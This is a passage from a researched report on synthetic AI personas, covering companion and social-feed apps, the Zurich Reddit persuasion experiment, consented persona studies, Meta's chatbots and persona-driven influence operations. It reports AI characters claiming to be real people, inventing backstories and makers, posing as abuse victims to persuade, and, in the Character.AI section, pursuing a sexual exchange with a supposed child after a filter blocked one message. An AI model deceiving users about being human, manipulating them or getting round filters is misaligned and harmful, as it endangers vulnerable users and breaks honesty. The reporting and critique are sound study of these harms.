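On Status and SocialAI, the user is always the main character, whereas on an ordinary network most posts are about somebody else and many get no reply. Nur considers this an advantage because the player is in charge of her story, and a positive person gets positivity back. Writing for Mind Matters, Peter Biles objects that SocialAI lets people choose the feedback they receive, which real relationships don't, and asks whether this leads to narcissism. He also fears that treating machines as persons will lead people to treat each other like machines.

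Biles offers no study of SocialAI's users to support this, and most single-player games revolve around one person without obvious harm. But most of those games don't imitate something the player also does in real life. Someone used to thirty instant replies might be more disappointed when a real post gets two. No experiment has established whether this happens, though one would be fairly easy to run.

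Users at the centre are not always flattered. The fourth most popular character in Lee and Joseph's sample is a bully whose greeting calls the user a dweeb. According to its store listing, a player in Status may "get cancelled". People evidently enjoy some hostility when they have chosen it and can stop it at any time, which is difficult to do with a real crowd of angry strangers.

Users of these apps also seek contact with other people. Some Character.AI creators used their characters' greetings to ask for requests or advertise their accounts elsewhere. Lee and Joseph take this as a sign that the site serves its creators badly as a social network. Nur reports that almost 200,000 people joined the Discord server for Status, where they share screenshots. The app's store listing now mentions multiplayer games that people join with an invite code. Status players therefore aren't necessarily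 alone, although the figures don't show how many share screenshots or join multiplayer games.

### Attachment without deception

People become attached to characters they know a model is playing, much as readers grieve for characters in novels without believing in them. The Star's *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) reports on AI companions in China that range from romantic partners to recreations of dead relatives. A daughter who talks to a recreation of her dead father knows that the program isn't him.

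People who know that a character is generated can also hold different beliefs about what it is. Lee and Joseph cite interviews in which some people who used chatbots for mental health support regarded the chatbot as something like a diary, while others regarded it as fully conscious. Other research they cite found that users of the companion app Replika became more attached, sometimes to the point of dependence, when they saw it as humanlike. When Replika's characters expressed worries of their own, some users felt that the relationship had become more equal, while others felt burdened by having to look after the character.

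The evidence on loneliness is mixed. In a 2024 study of active companion users, also cited by Lee and Joseph, longer sessions were associated with more loneliness among people who strongly wanted real friends and less among those who didn't. The chatbot may crowd out friends, or the people who most miss having friends may spend the longest with it. Replika also seems to have helped some users, including a few who had been thinking about suicide. All of these findings concern one-to-one companions, and a feed with many fictional characters may well affect people differently.

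Users who become attached to a generated character depend on the company that runs it. The character can disappear if the company closes, or start behaving differently if the company changes the model, whereas readers can keep a novel even after its publisher fails.

Privacy is also a problem, because what a user tells an invented character may be true. The psychologist character on Character.AI opens by asking what brings the user there today, and the site has many other characters for people who want to vent. Users who answered honestly put real secrets into the chat histories that are now for sale. Brinsa reports that the $10 million bid depends on transferring those records without asking users again.

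### Children and teenagers

Nur's case for Status as a safer alternative to social media is strongest on the risks posed by other people. A girl playing alone can't meet a predator or have classmates gang up on her. The developer of The Feed, a similar app billed as a "social network with no humans", likewise promises in its terms that no strangers can message the user. Multiplayer games weaken this protection, though joining by invite code is still much safer than using an open network.

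The remaining danger comes from the characters themselves. Nur says Status relies on the moderation built into its models, further instructions in its prompts and WishRoll's own systems. Brinsa describes a case on Character.AI in which a similar filter fell short. A researcher posed as a 12-year-old, and a character who gave his age as 21 engaged in a sexual exchange with her. When a filter blocked one of the messages, the character tried to move the supposed child to a private chat, telling her that "no one can see us." The chat was already private, but blocking one message had not stopped the character from pursuing the exchange.

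In 2024, a lawsuit blamed Character.AI for the suicide of a 14-year-old boy who had spent much of his last few weeks talking to a chatbot playing Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, refers to claims that the company's products contributed to several teenagers' suicides and encouraged others to be violent towards their families. These are allegations, but they are serious enough to justify precautions before anyone has measured the risk. In November 2025, Character.AI banned minors from open-ended chat.

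Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, goes further and considers all social AI companions an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18. Its evidence includes a report from parents that their daughter had encountered sexualized conversations on Character.AI from about age nine. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* also calls for age checks that don't rely solely on the age users give, and for more research on long-term effects.

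Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues against blanket bans and age verification. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose sees the nearly 100 chatbot safety bills in US states as partly a moral panic that could cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose instead proposes better parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Some users also dislike age checks. One App Store reviewer of Character.AI thought it was crazy to verify people's ages before letting them chat, since the app was made for chatting.

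The worst cases reported involve long or sexual private conversations rather than public posts, so it makes sense to treat private chat more strictly than a game in which fictional villagers comment on Snow White. In practice the two are hard to separate. Status has private messages with read receipts, and subscribers can have characters contact them first, which is much like having a companion app inside the game. The App Store rates Status as suitable from age nine, based on infrequent crude humour and suggestive themes. That rating has little to do with how attached a nine-year-old might become to the characters.

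### Real people and borrowed worlds

About a tenth of the interactions with fandom characters in Lee and Joseph's study, 2.2 billion in all, were with versions of real people, mostly K-pop singers, other celebrities and athletes. The researcher on Butterflies found an account that plainly portrayed the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un. Common Sense Media says Character.AI removed characters based on Adolf Hitler and Saddam Hussein after a 2023 report, but it found that similar ones were still easy to locate.

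Fans wrote stories about real singers long before language models existed. An AI version of a singer can also answer questions that no story covered, and Hwb's *Character.AI*, a Welsh government guide for families, explains that users can call characters and hear them reply in a generated voice. Users know they aren't talking to the real singer, but she hasn't agreed to the imitation and can't know what is said in her name in millions of private chats.

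Status also lets players post as Taylor Swift while mock news accounts report on her. Players like to share screenshots, so a realistic news post about her could easily reach people who have never heard of the game.

Lee and Joseph regard most of Character.AI as fairly harmless fan fiction of the kind people have long shared on other sites. But fan writers usually give their stories away, while Status charges for extra actions in worlds that other companies own. Buckenham expects those owners to cause legal trouble if the game becomes established. WishRoll might cope better than some of its competitors, because nobody owns the wish to experience being famous, which Nur reports is the biggest driver of engagement, ahead of Harry Potter and Star Wars.

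## Experiments that passed synthetic personas off as people

Between November 2024 and March 2025, users of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView unknowingly argued with invented characters, whereas Status players choose to do so. On the forum, which has almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta". Researchers at the University of Zurich, who have remained anonymous, ran accounts that posted comments generated by language models, then counted the deltas those comments received.

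### What the Zurich researchers did

According to the researchers' extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, software skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned each of the others to one of three conditions. For each one, it then generated 16 candidate replies, which another model compared in a knockout tournament. An account posted the winner after a random delay of at least ten minutes. The researchers say they reviewed every comment to make sure it was harmless.

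| Condition | What the reply was based on | Comments that earned a delta (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 17% (12–23%) |
| Personalization | The post and the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by a model from up to 100 earlier posts and comments | 18% (13–25%) |
| Community Aligned | The post, using a model fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas | 9% (5–14%) |
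| Human baseline | – | 3% (2–3%) |

The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the results cover only the 478 that were still there afterwards.

Information about the poster made little difference, if any. Training on the forum's own successful comments seems to have made the replies less persuasive, but the lower rate could be due to the choice of model and not the style. The first two conditions used a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, while the third used only a fine-tuned GPT-4o.

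### The invented identities

In *META* (2025), the forum's moderators, the CMV Mod Team, wrote that the accounts had pretended to be, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specializing in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. Another account mentioned a job at a domestic violence shelter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* describes an account that argued against a ban on paid surrogacy by claiming to have been a surrogate mother.

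In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed the moderators to release them. They used a language model to label the comments and found that 657 of them, or 43%, claimed an identity in the first person. They checked 100 of the model's decisions about identity and found no systematic errors. Of all the comments, 65% appealed to personal experience, while only 4% claimed formal credentials.

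The false identities were probably not limited to the Personalization condition, although The Decoder suggests they were part of it. If each condition produced about a third of the comments, Personalization accounted for roughly 511, fewer than the 657 that claimed an identity, so some of those claims must have come from the other conditions. Personalization determined what the model knew about the poster rather than the identity the commenter claimed.

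The experiment therefore can't show how much the fabricated backstories added to the comments' persuasiveness. A false claim to have been a surrogate may have persuaded a poster who would otherwise have ignored the argument, or it may have made no difference. To find out, the researchers would have had to allow such claims in some randomly chosen comments and forbid them in others.

Comparing the deltas for comments with and without an identity wouldn't solve the problem, because the two kinds of comment probably appeared in different discussions. An invented personal history is more useful in a thread about surrogacy than in one about Costco's chicken, which another of the accounts defended without claiming an identity. People may also be less willing to change their minds about surrogacy than about chicken.

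### Were the comments really six times as persuasive as human ones?

According to the abstract, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. The human baseline counts only direct replies to a post, which the forum's rules require to challenge the poster's view. A reply counts as successful if it earns a delta at any point in the discussion that follows. This baseline is fairly generous to the human commenters. In an older collection described in *ARGUS* (2026), 1,017,724 comments of all kinds earned 11,643 deltas, a rate of about 1.1%.

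But the average human comment is a low standard, because a person may write only one line, whereas the comments Jaidka and Ahmed analysed had a median length of 226 words. The abstract also makes a harder comparison, with individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. The Generic condition's success rate was in the 98th percentile of these users, and in the 96th percentile of those who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year. Careless commenters therefore can't explain the whole gap. The researchers also report that the advantage remained after they accounted for how quickly the comments appeared.

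The tournament is another reason for the high scores. A model acting as judge picked each comment from 16 candidates, and a person with 16 drafts and a good editor might also earn more deltas. Anyone running a real campaign could use the same method, so the result is still relevant to what such a campaign could achieve, but it is weaker evidence of how persuasive a typical generated comment is.

The deletions are more troubling because they may depend on how the discussion went. The researchers discarded the 55% of posts that later disappeared. If people who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining posts would come from an unusually receptive group. Random assignment wouldn't remove this bias from the comparison with human comments.

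If the three conditions were about equal in size, about 70 of the 478 comments earned deltas. If none of the comments on the 583 missing posts earned one, the overall rate would be about 6.6%. The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, which is 7.7%. Both rates are more than twice the human baseline, and the first is probably too low. The generated comments probably did better than ordinary human ones, but the exact multiple is uncertain.

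A delta also doesn't necessarily mean that someone changed sides. In a discussion printed in the abstract, a poster who favours higher pay for teachers of shortage subjects awards one to a reply that raised factors the poster had ignored. Nobody asked the posters a month later what they believed.

### Who noticed

According to the abstract, no user ever raised concerns that AI had generated the comments. The researchers take this to confirm that generated text is hard to recognize, which fits the laboratory results. However, the moderators later had to reassure users that discussing the fake accounts would not violate the forum's Rule 3. This suggests that the rule normally discourages such accusations, so some users may have been suspicious and kept quiet.

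Reddit's software did better: Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded* reports that the company removed 21 of the 34 accounts. In Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, a spokesperson says Reddit had identified most of them before the experiment became known. The experiment continued with the remaining accounts.

### The dispute over the experiment

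The researchers first contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after collecting their data. They apologized for breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. They also pointed out that people come to the forum to hear arguments against their views.

The moderators replied that they would have refused permission, because their users had agreed to debate other people, not to take part in an experiment or have a model guess their ethnicity from old posts. They also noted that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without involving anyone who hadn't consented. They filed a complaint asking the university to apologize, review how the study had been approved and advise against publication, and on 26 April they told the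 forum's users about the experiment.

The abstract says that the university's ethics committee approved the study. In 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, however, a university spokesperson says the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging". It had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules fully. This advice was not legally binding. The moderators add that the committee had considered a study that used arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalized arguments without consulting it again.

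Other details damage the researchers' case. 404 Media published the prompt used to profile posters, which falsely states that they "have provided informed consent". In a Reddit comment quoted in an AI Incident Database report, the researchers maintained that "none of the comments advocate for harmful positions", but The Decoder found one account arguing that people born with severe disabilities should be killed.

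After the complaint, the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, including coordination with online communities. But it considered the risks minimal and the findings too important to suppress. Outside researchers were harsher. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, the information scientist Casey Fiesler calls the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she has ever seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether people will still trust that they are debating humans on the forum, and whether it can work if they don't.

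Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then apologized for the distress, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data. Retraction Watch kept a copy of the abstract, so the main figures still circulate without the records needed to check the deletions. The decision not to publish may discourage similar experiments, as the moderators hoped, but it also makes the results harder to correct.

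The researchers' best argument, that people behave differently when they know they are being studied, may justify some concealment in some studies, but it doesn't justify the false identities. The experiment compared personalization and style, so the researchers could have instructed the AI not to invent personal experiences and still kept all three conditions. Instead, users read about rapes and illnesses that never happened, and the design didn't let the researchers measure the effect of those stories.

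### A simulated feed with consent

In *The Neighborhood*, presented at the 2026 International AAAI Conference on Web and Social Media (ICWSM), Yu, Simón and Wilson also hid their study's purpose, but from people who had agreed to take part in research. They told paid volunteers that they were trying out an experimental social media platform. The other users were bots, and the model Llama 3 70B wrote their profiles and more than 800 posts. The model also answered the volunteers' posts and comments, and 422 prepared replies appeared gradually to make the site feel busy. Each volunteer had a separate copy of the platform, so nobody met another real person.

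After at least five minutes on the feed, participants were told that AI can infer personal traits from social media activity. The researchers then asked for permission to run such an analysis on their activity in the feed. Participants could refuse and still stay in the study and be paid. Of the 262 participants, 218 agreed and received a report in which GPT-4o guessed their age, gender, region and other traits and explained its reasoning.

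The model's guesses matched the participants' records on Prolific, the site that recruited them, 78% of the time for gender and 43% of the time for age. If the researchers used the same five age bands as in their preliminary test, guessing 27 to 45 for everyone would have been right about half the time, which is better than the model did. Some volunteers had also put their region in their profiles, which the model could read, so not every correct answer required an inference.

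Some participants were "freaked out" by the accuracy of the reports, and 56.7% expected to think more carefully about what they revealed online. The researchers asked immediately afterwards and didn't follow up, so it is unknown whether participants did.

The two studies profiled people in very similar ways, and both prompts begin by telling the model that it is an expert investigator. The Zurich researchers used the profile to argue with someone who didn't know it existed, while Yu and colleagues showed it to the person it described, after asking permission a second time. The Zurich posters were never asked, and they learned about the experiment from the moderators' public announcement.

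The debriefing in *The Neighborhood* covers the profiling in detail, but the paper doesn't mention telling participants that the other users were bots. Some may have guessed from a closing survey question that calls the site a "mock social media platform". The harm was probably small, since participants had little time to become attached to the bots, but a sentence about it would have been easy to add.

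### Does it help to claim to be human?

Two later experiments come closer to the missing test because they randomly varied what participants were told about the speaker. In both, a language model argued against a belief the participant had described.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they would talk to an AI and the others that they would talk to an "expert". All of them talked to GPT-4o. Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and confidence in other poorly supported beliefs by about 5. Neither the description of the speaker nor a more humanlike tone made a significant difference.

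The word "expert" only implied that the partner was human. In that group, 45% of participants later wrote about their partner clearly as a person, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result.

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande et al., 2026) used a much more elaborate deception. Participants who held conspiracy beliefs about COVID-19 debated them with Claude Sonnet 4. Some were told that it was an AI, and others that it was a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. The supposed humans had backstories explaining why they were there, replied after a delay and made occasional spelling mistakes. The experiment ran only during office hours.

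| Group | Average change in confidence, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Unrelated chat about the fire department | +0.8 |
| Debate with a partner labelled AI | −7 |
| Debate with a partner labelled human | −13 |

The human label seemed to make the debate nearly twice as effective, whichever of the three occupations the partner claimed. But the researchers had excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, leaving about 181 in that group. If those 87 hadn't changed their minds, the average for everyone given the human label would be just under 9 points, much closer to the AI group's 7. The higher average, which excludes the doubters, estimates the effect when the deception works, while the lower one is a cautious estimate of what a deceiver could expect overall.

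Ballot and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Boissin's because health matters more to people, or because people had become more suspicious of AI by the time of the later study. Another possible reason is that both of their versions used a humanlike tone, which may have seemed odd coming from a declared AI. The earlier research that Boissin and colleagues cite is mixed. In a working paper, corrections were more persuasive when they carried a human expert's name, but a meta-analysis found no consistent advantage for human sources.

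The participants in Ballot and colleagues' study had agreed in advance to studies involving deception. The researchers told everyone the truth afterwards and offered to remove their data. They also instructed the model to admit to being an AI if anyone asked. The experiment still found an effect with these safeguards in place, which weakens the claim that research on false identities has to use people who haven't consented.

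An AI can hide its aim without hiding that it is an AI. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), participants knew they were using an AI assistant but not that it was arguing for one side on universal basic income. Eight weeks of this had little effect on their political views, so hiding the aim doesn't guarantee that persuasion will work. The result doesn't show whether posing as a person would have made the assistant more persuasive.

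### What a false life story might add

Being a journalist is a fairly minimal identity. The Zurich accounts claimed personal experience of the topic under discussion, and none of these experiments tested that kind of claim. The related evidence is mixed.

In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), people read AI-written stories based on a community's feedback. Stories focused on experiences produced more respect and trust towards people with other views than stories focused on opinions. Some readers were upset to learn that an AI had written them. These results suggest that a convincing account of an experience could make a commenter more persuasive, at least until readers learn that an AI wrote it.

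On the other hand, *Just the Facts* (2026) links larger reductions in conspiracy beliefs to factual argument, not to storytelling, rapport or appeals to empathy. A personal story may backfire if it makes the speaker seem biased. For example, a surrogate mother who defends paid surrogacy knows the subject but also has a stake in it. Ballot and colleagues found that participants saw the supposed humans as more neutral than the AI, which statistically accounted for much of the human label's advantage. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people told that a model was politically biased rated it as less persuasive.

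*Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* describes an experiment that does vary claimed experiences. An AI counsellor disclosed nothing, a little or a lot about "its own experiences", and participants rated qualities such as intimacy and trust. Those ratings can't show whether anyone would change their mind about a political question.

A direct test would give two groups the same argument and add a sentence of personal history for only one of them. For example, both groups could read Bridie's case for faster flood compensation, but only one would read that she had lost her bakery. Researchers could avoid inventing anything by asking real flood victims for both the argument and the sentence.

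## Documented cases of synthetic personas taken for real people

After an experiment, researchers usually tell participants which characters were invented. People who meet a generated character outside an experiment may never learn that it isn't a real person. Most known cases were discovered because a journalist, a relative or a software company read the messages.

### Meta's forgotten characters

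In autumn 2023, Meta launched 28 AI characters, many associated with famous athletes, rappers and influencers. Billie, for example, had the face of the model Kendall Jenner and offered advice as "your ride-or-die older sister". Horwitz (2025) reports in the Reuters article *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* that Meta deleted these personas within a year, calling them a learning experience.

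But some of Meta's profiles from that period survived. According to 404 Media's *Meta's AI Profiles Are Indistinguishable From Terrible Spam That Took Over Facebook*, almost all users had ignored them and they had posted nothing since April 2024, but they still answered private messages. At the end of December 2024, the Meta executive Connor Hayes told the *Financial Times* that AI characters would in time "exist on our platforms, kind of in the same way that accounts do". People searched for these characters, found the old profiles, and assumed Hayes's plan was already under way.

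One of the old profiles was Liv, a "proud Black queer momma of 2 & truth-teller". When *Washington Post* columnist Karen Attiah asked who had created it, Liv described a team of "10 white men, 1 white woman, and 1 Asian male" and added that its own existence was perpetuating harm. Liv had told a white friend of Attiah's that it was Italian American. When Attiah asked about this, Liv called it a "false backstory" and claimed that its creators had treated white as the default identity. Ma (2025) recounts the exchange in *Meta AI accounts turn on the company that created them* but calls the profile Liz.

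Grandpa Brian, an AI persona presented as a retired Black entrepreneur born in Harlem in 1938, first told a CNN reporter that it was a composite of a real man named Brian and 99 other people. It said the material came from interviews with retirees at a New York nonprofit called Seniors Share Wisdom, but GZERO Media's *Meta wants AI users but maybe not like this* points out that no such nonprofit exists. The persona later said that its biography was entirely fictional but "based on a composite" of real people's lives. It named an Indian-American developer and an African American consultant as its makers, and compared its grandfatherly affection to the tactics of cult leaders.

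Meta deleted the remaining profiles within days. A spokeswoman called them an early experiment and said a bug was preventing people from blocking them. That is a good reason to remove them, but the profiles had been online for more than a year, and Meta removed them the same week that screenshots of them spread, so the bad publicity probably affected the timing.

### Why a character invents its makers

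Attiah and the CNN reporter knew that they were talking to software, but they and many readers risked believing the characters' accounts of how Meta had made them. Ma describes several of the answers as admissions, and GZERO Media reports that Liv "disclosed" the make-up of her team. But Meta did not respond when CNN asked whether Brian's story was credible, and there is little reason to think that either character had access to the facts.

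To answer correctly, the model would need information about the team in its prompt or training text. Developers have no particular reason to list themselves in a persona prompt. The training text is also unlikely to contain this information, because developers normally train a model before they write personas for it.

The model still has to produce a reply. "I don't know" is possible, but it may not be the most probable reply for a character whose profile calls her a truth-teller. Attiah's questions also suggested a familiar story, in which a technology company with few Black employees makes a product about Black people, and an exact headcount fits that story well. Once the headcount is in the conversation, later replies have to be consistent with it, so an apology and a promise to do better become likely. Liv asked whether such a "redemption arc" seemed possible.

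Shanahan and colleagues' game of twenty questions works in the same way: the model can reveal an object it never chose. The model probably generated the name of Brian's nonprofit like this, as a plausible name for an organization that might interview retirees. The confessions are no more reliable than the claims they replaced. Brian's claim that Meta wanted to increase engagement among older users may well have been true, but a model could produce that answer from the many published criticisms of social media.

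This explanation is based on how language models generally work, not on an inspection of Meta's prompts, and it is incomplete. Liv's public profile already described her as Black, so the model should not have needed to make up an ethnicity for her. Either the chat software didn't give the model that part of the profile, or the model didn't follow it.

Developers can reduce the problem by storing facts about a character's origin. Bridie's prompt could state which company made her, that she is fictional, and that she has no other information about her development. She might still invent a programmer if a user pressed her, but the model would have a true answer available.

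### Big sis Billie

After deleting Billie, its chatbot based on Kendall Jenner's likeness, Meta kept a variant called Big sis Billie on Facebook Messenger. The variant had a stylized picture of a different dark-haired woman but opened conversations with the same greeting, introducing itself as "your older sister and confidante". Users create most of the thousands of chatbots on Meta's platforms, but Meta created this one.

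Thongbue Wongbandue, known as Bue, was a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey. He had never fully regained his mental focus after a stroke in 2017, and by early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion. His wife, Linda, had booked him a dementia screening, but the earliest available appointment was three months away. Facebook was his main social outlet outside the family.

Horwitz read Bue's entire conversation with Billie, which is about a thousand words long. It began when Bue typed the letter "T", apparently by mistake. He first treated Billie as a sister and suggested that she visit him. She asked whether he meant a "sisterly sleepover" or something more. He told her that he'd had a stroke and was confused, and that he liked her. She then confessed to feelings that went beyond sisterly love, and he replied that they should wait and meet first. He never asked for romantic role-play.

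Billie offered to come to New Jersey that weekend, but Bue suggested visiting her instead. He asked her repeatedly whether she was real. "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" she answered. When he asked where she lived, she gave him a door code and the address 123 Main Street, Apartment 404, New York, and asked whether to expect a kiss.

In a romance that both sides understand to be fiction, a woman whose admirer doubts her would insist that she was real, and the model produced a line that suited that scene. But Bue was asking about the real world, because he was deciding whether to travel. The model probably made up the address too, since 123 Main Street is a common placeholder on American sample forms.

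On 25 March 2025, Bue packed a suitcase. Linda, who didn't know about Billie, thought someone was luring him to the city to rob him. She put their daughter Julie on the phone, took him on an errand and finally hid his phone. Their son called the police, who said they couldn't stop him but persuaded him to carry a tracking device. At 8:45 that evening, he hurried out to catch a train. About two miles from home, he fell near a car park at Rutgers University and injured his head and neck. He died on 28 March after three days on life support.

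The family found the messages the day after his fall, at the top of his Messenger inbox, above his chats with relatives and with friends in Thailand. Linda asked who Billie was, and Julie had to explain that Billie was an AI.

### What Bue could see on the screen

Meta disclosed that Billie was an AI. A notice at the top of the chat read "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate," but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in smaller type beneath her name. A blue check mark, which Meta says is meant to signal that a profile is authentic, appeared next to her profile picture throughout the conversation.

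Billie was labelled as an AI persona, but other signals competed with the labels. The check mark may have been accurate in that the profile belonged to Meta, but a user could easily take it to mean that Meta had verified a woman's identity. The notice warned only that messages might be inaccurate, which is a weak safeguard against a character who insists that she is real and waiting at home.

Where Bue met Billie may also have mattered. Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, told Reuters that chatbots seem more human when they are placed among people's private messages, because users are used to treating that space as personal. Billie's messages appeared in Bue's inbox in the same format as those from his family and old friends.

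### Meta's rules, and what has changed

Reuters also obtained access to Meta's internal standards for chatbot behaviour, a document of more than 200 pages. It did not restrict chatbots from telling users they were real people or from proposing to meet in person. It also did not require chatbots to give accurate information, and it allowed them to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children.

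After Reuters asked about the document in August 2025, Meta removed the provisions on romance with children, calling them erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. At that time, it had not changed the provisions allowing false information and romantic role-play with adults. It declined to comment on Bue's death or explain why its chatbots could tell users they were real.

A Reuters reporter also tried the characters four months after Bue died. Billie and others still flirted, suggested meetings without prompting and told the reporter that they were real people. Billie proposed a date at a real rooftop bar in Manhattan, which is arguably more dangerous than an invented address because a user who looked it up would find that it exists.

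Later changes have mostly concerned minors. In October 2025, Meta announced that parents would be able to turn off their children's chats with AI characters, block particular characters, and see the topics of the chats without reading them in full (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters until an updated version was ready. The suspension applied worldwide, according to The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors*. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (2026) reports that it included users who gave an adult birth date but whom Meta's software suspected of being younger. Teenagers kept access to Meta's ordinary AI assistant.

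Meta announced it a week before a trial in Los Angeles over harm to children from its apps. That case did not involve Bue, whose family do not seem to have sued. The U.S. Virgin Islands Department of Justice also joined a coalition of 42 attorneys general that asked Meta, OpenAI, Google and other companies for stronger safeguards, especially for vulnerable users who may not realize the risks. But parental controls and age checks would not have helped Bue, who was 76 and confused.

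### What one death can establish

Bue's case proves that a labelled persona can convince someone that she is a real woman, and the transcript shows how it happened. It is less clear how much each part of the conversation contributed to his death. The conversation gave him a reason to travel and a place to go, but the immediate cause of death was a fall, which could have happened on any hurried walk in the dark. Julie thinks he would probably have given up the idea if Billie hadn't claimed to be real. That seems likely, since he kept asking whether she was, but it can't be tested.

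The case also doesn't show how often people make the same mistake. Bue's family looked through his phone to find out why he had left. If he had believed in Billie but stayed at home, they might never have read the messages. Public cases may therefore be much worse than typical ones and only a small fraction of the total. The reporter's later chats show that Billie's behaviour was not a one-off malfunction, but not how many adults believed her.

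### Influencers and customers who don't exist

Bue's mistake made little or no money for anyone. People who create personas to sell products or promote political views benefit more directly when others believe the personas are real.

*Explaining AI influencer* (Rijo, 2026) describes AI influencers as generated characters who build an audience on social media and advertise products to it, much as human influencers do. *These 5 'influencers' are taking over social media* (Kandangwa, 2026) introduces several, including the models Shudu Gram and Milla Sofia and a grandmother who is supposedly friends with the Biebers. They appear to attend Paris Fashion Week and receive invitations to top restaurants.

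A synthetic influencer can be open fiction if followers know that she is invented. The famous examples are probably unrepresentative, since they are famous partly for not being human. A minor account that no journalist has covered is more likely to pass as a person.

Invented customers are a clearer case of deception. In June 2026, an investigation by *The Guardian*, summarized in PYMNTS's *Brands Employing AI-Created Influencers on Social Media* (2026), found that brands were using AI to generate what looked like real customers' experiences without telling viewers that the customers were invented. A model in an ordinary advertisement may never have bought the product either, but viewers don't usually rely on her experience. They watch a customer's review because the customer is supposed to have tried the product. If a flour company had Bridie tell her followers that its flour never lets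 her down, the endorsement would be worthless even if the flour were excellent, because she can't have used it.

The same article quotes the consumer group Which?, whose own test found that 70% of people couldn't correctly identify all the real and fake videos it showed them. A single mistake counted as failure, so people may have judged most of the videos correctly. If there were ten videos and people judged each one correctly 89% of the time, about 69% of people would still get at least one wrong, assuming the mistakes were independent. The figure is good evidence that most people can be fooled at some point, but not that they are usually fooled. PYMNTS's summary of the *Guardian* investigation also doesn't give the share of advertisements that use invented customers.

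### Seven journalists

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind an operation it called "Bogus Bylines". The operators had invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to revise articles, pitch them to editors and write social media comments. Their accounts appeared to originate in Iran. OpenAI couldn't identify the operators but thought their activity looked like an influence campaign for hire, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

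The seven had ordinary names, such as Ervin B. Hoskins and Sophia Gonzalez, and most were supposedly American. Their biographies described freelance writers interested in international affairs, human rights and conflict. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) reports that several also had social media profiles, so an editor who searched for a name could find what looked like confirmation. These backstories are much thinner than those of the Zurich accounts. They were meant only to keep editors from doubting the author, and a dramatic life story might have raised more questions.

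The *Port St. Joe Star*, a Florida weekly, published one of Hoskins's columns, which warned Americans about the consequences of the war with Iran. The column came from PeaceVoice, an organization that had supplied the paper with articles for years. The publisher found the column thoughtful and trusted PeaceVoice, so he didn't check who Hoskins was. PeaceVoice hadn't known that Hoskins was invented either, and afterwards tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions. That may help, but the more serious problem was that the author didn't exist, and a rule about AI wouldn't stop an invented journalist whose articles a person had written.

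Hoskins posted on the American site Daily Kos, in a community section that anyone can join and that staff don't review in advance. Its rules forbid pretending to be someone else, but his posts were still up when NPR reported on them. *Middle East Monitor*, based in Britain, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors and later took down their author pages.

*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) gives figures for the operation's reach. The last row of the table comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), which describes an earlier Iranian operation whose accounts posed as Latinos.

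| Activity | Known reach |
|---|---|
| Articles by the seven journalists, July 2025 to October 2026 | Nearly 100 published or republished in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers |
| Social media comments from the same operation | Few likes, views or replies |
| Posts by the earlier accounts | Typically 150–350 views each, with no likes, shares or comments |

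The comparison suggests that a false identity is most useful when it gets material into a publication that already has readers. OpenAI drew a similar conclusion after comparing the operations' efforts to place stories in established media with their fake social media accounts. But an outlet's follower count doesn't show how many people read a particular article, and nobody has measured whether the articles changed anyone's mind. Mina also notes that an article could make a legitimate criticism of American policy while misleading readers about who was making it.

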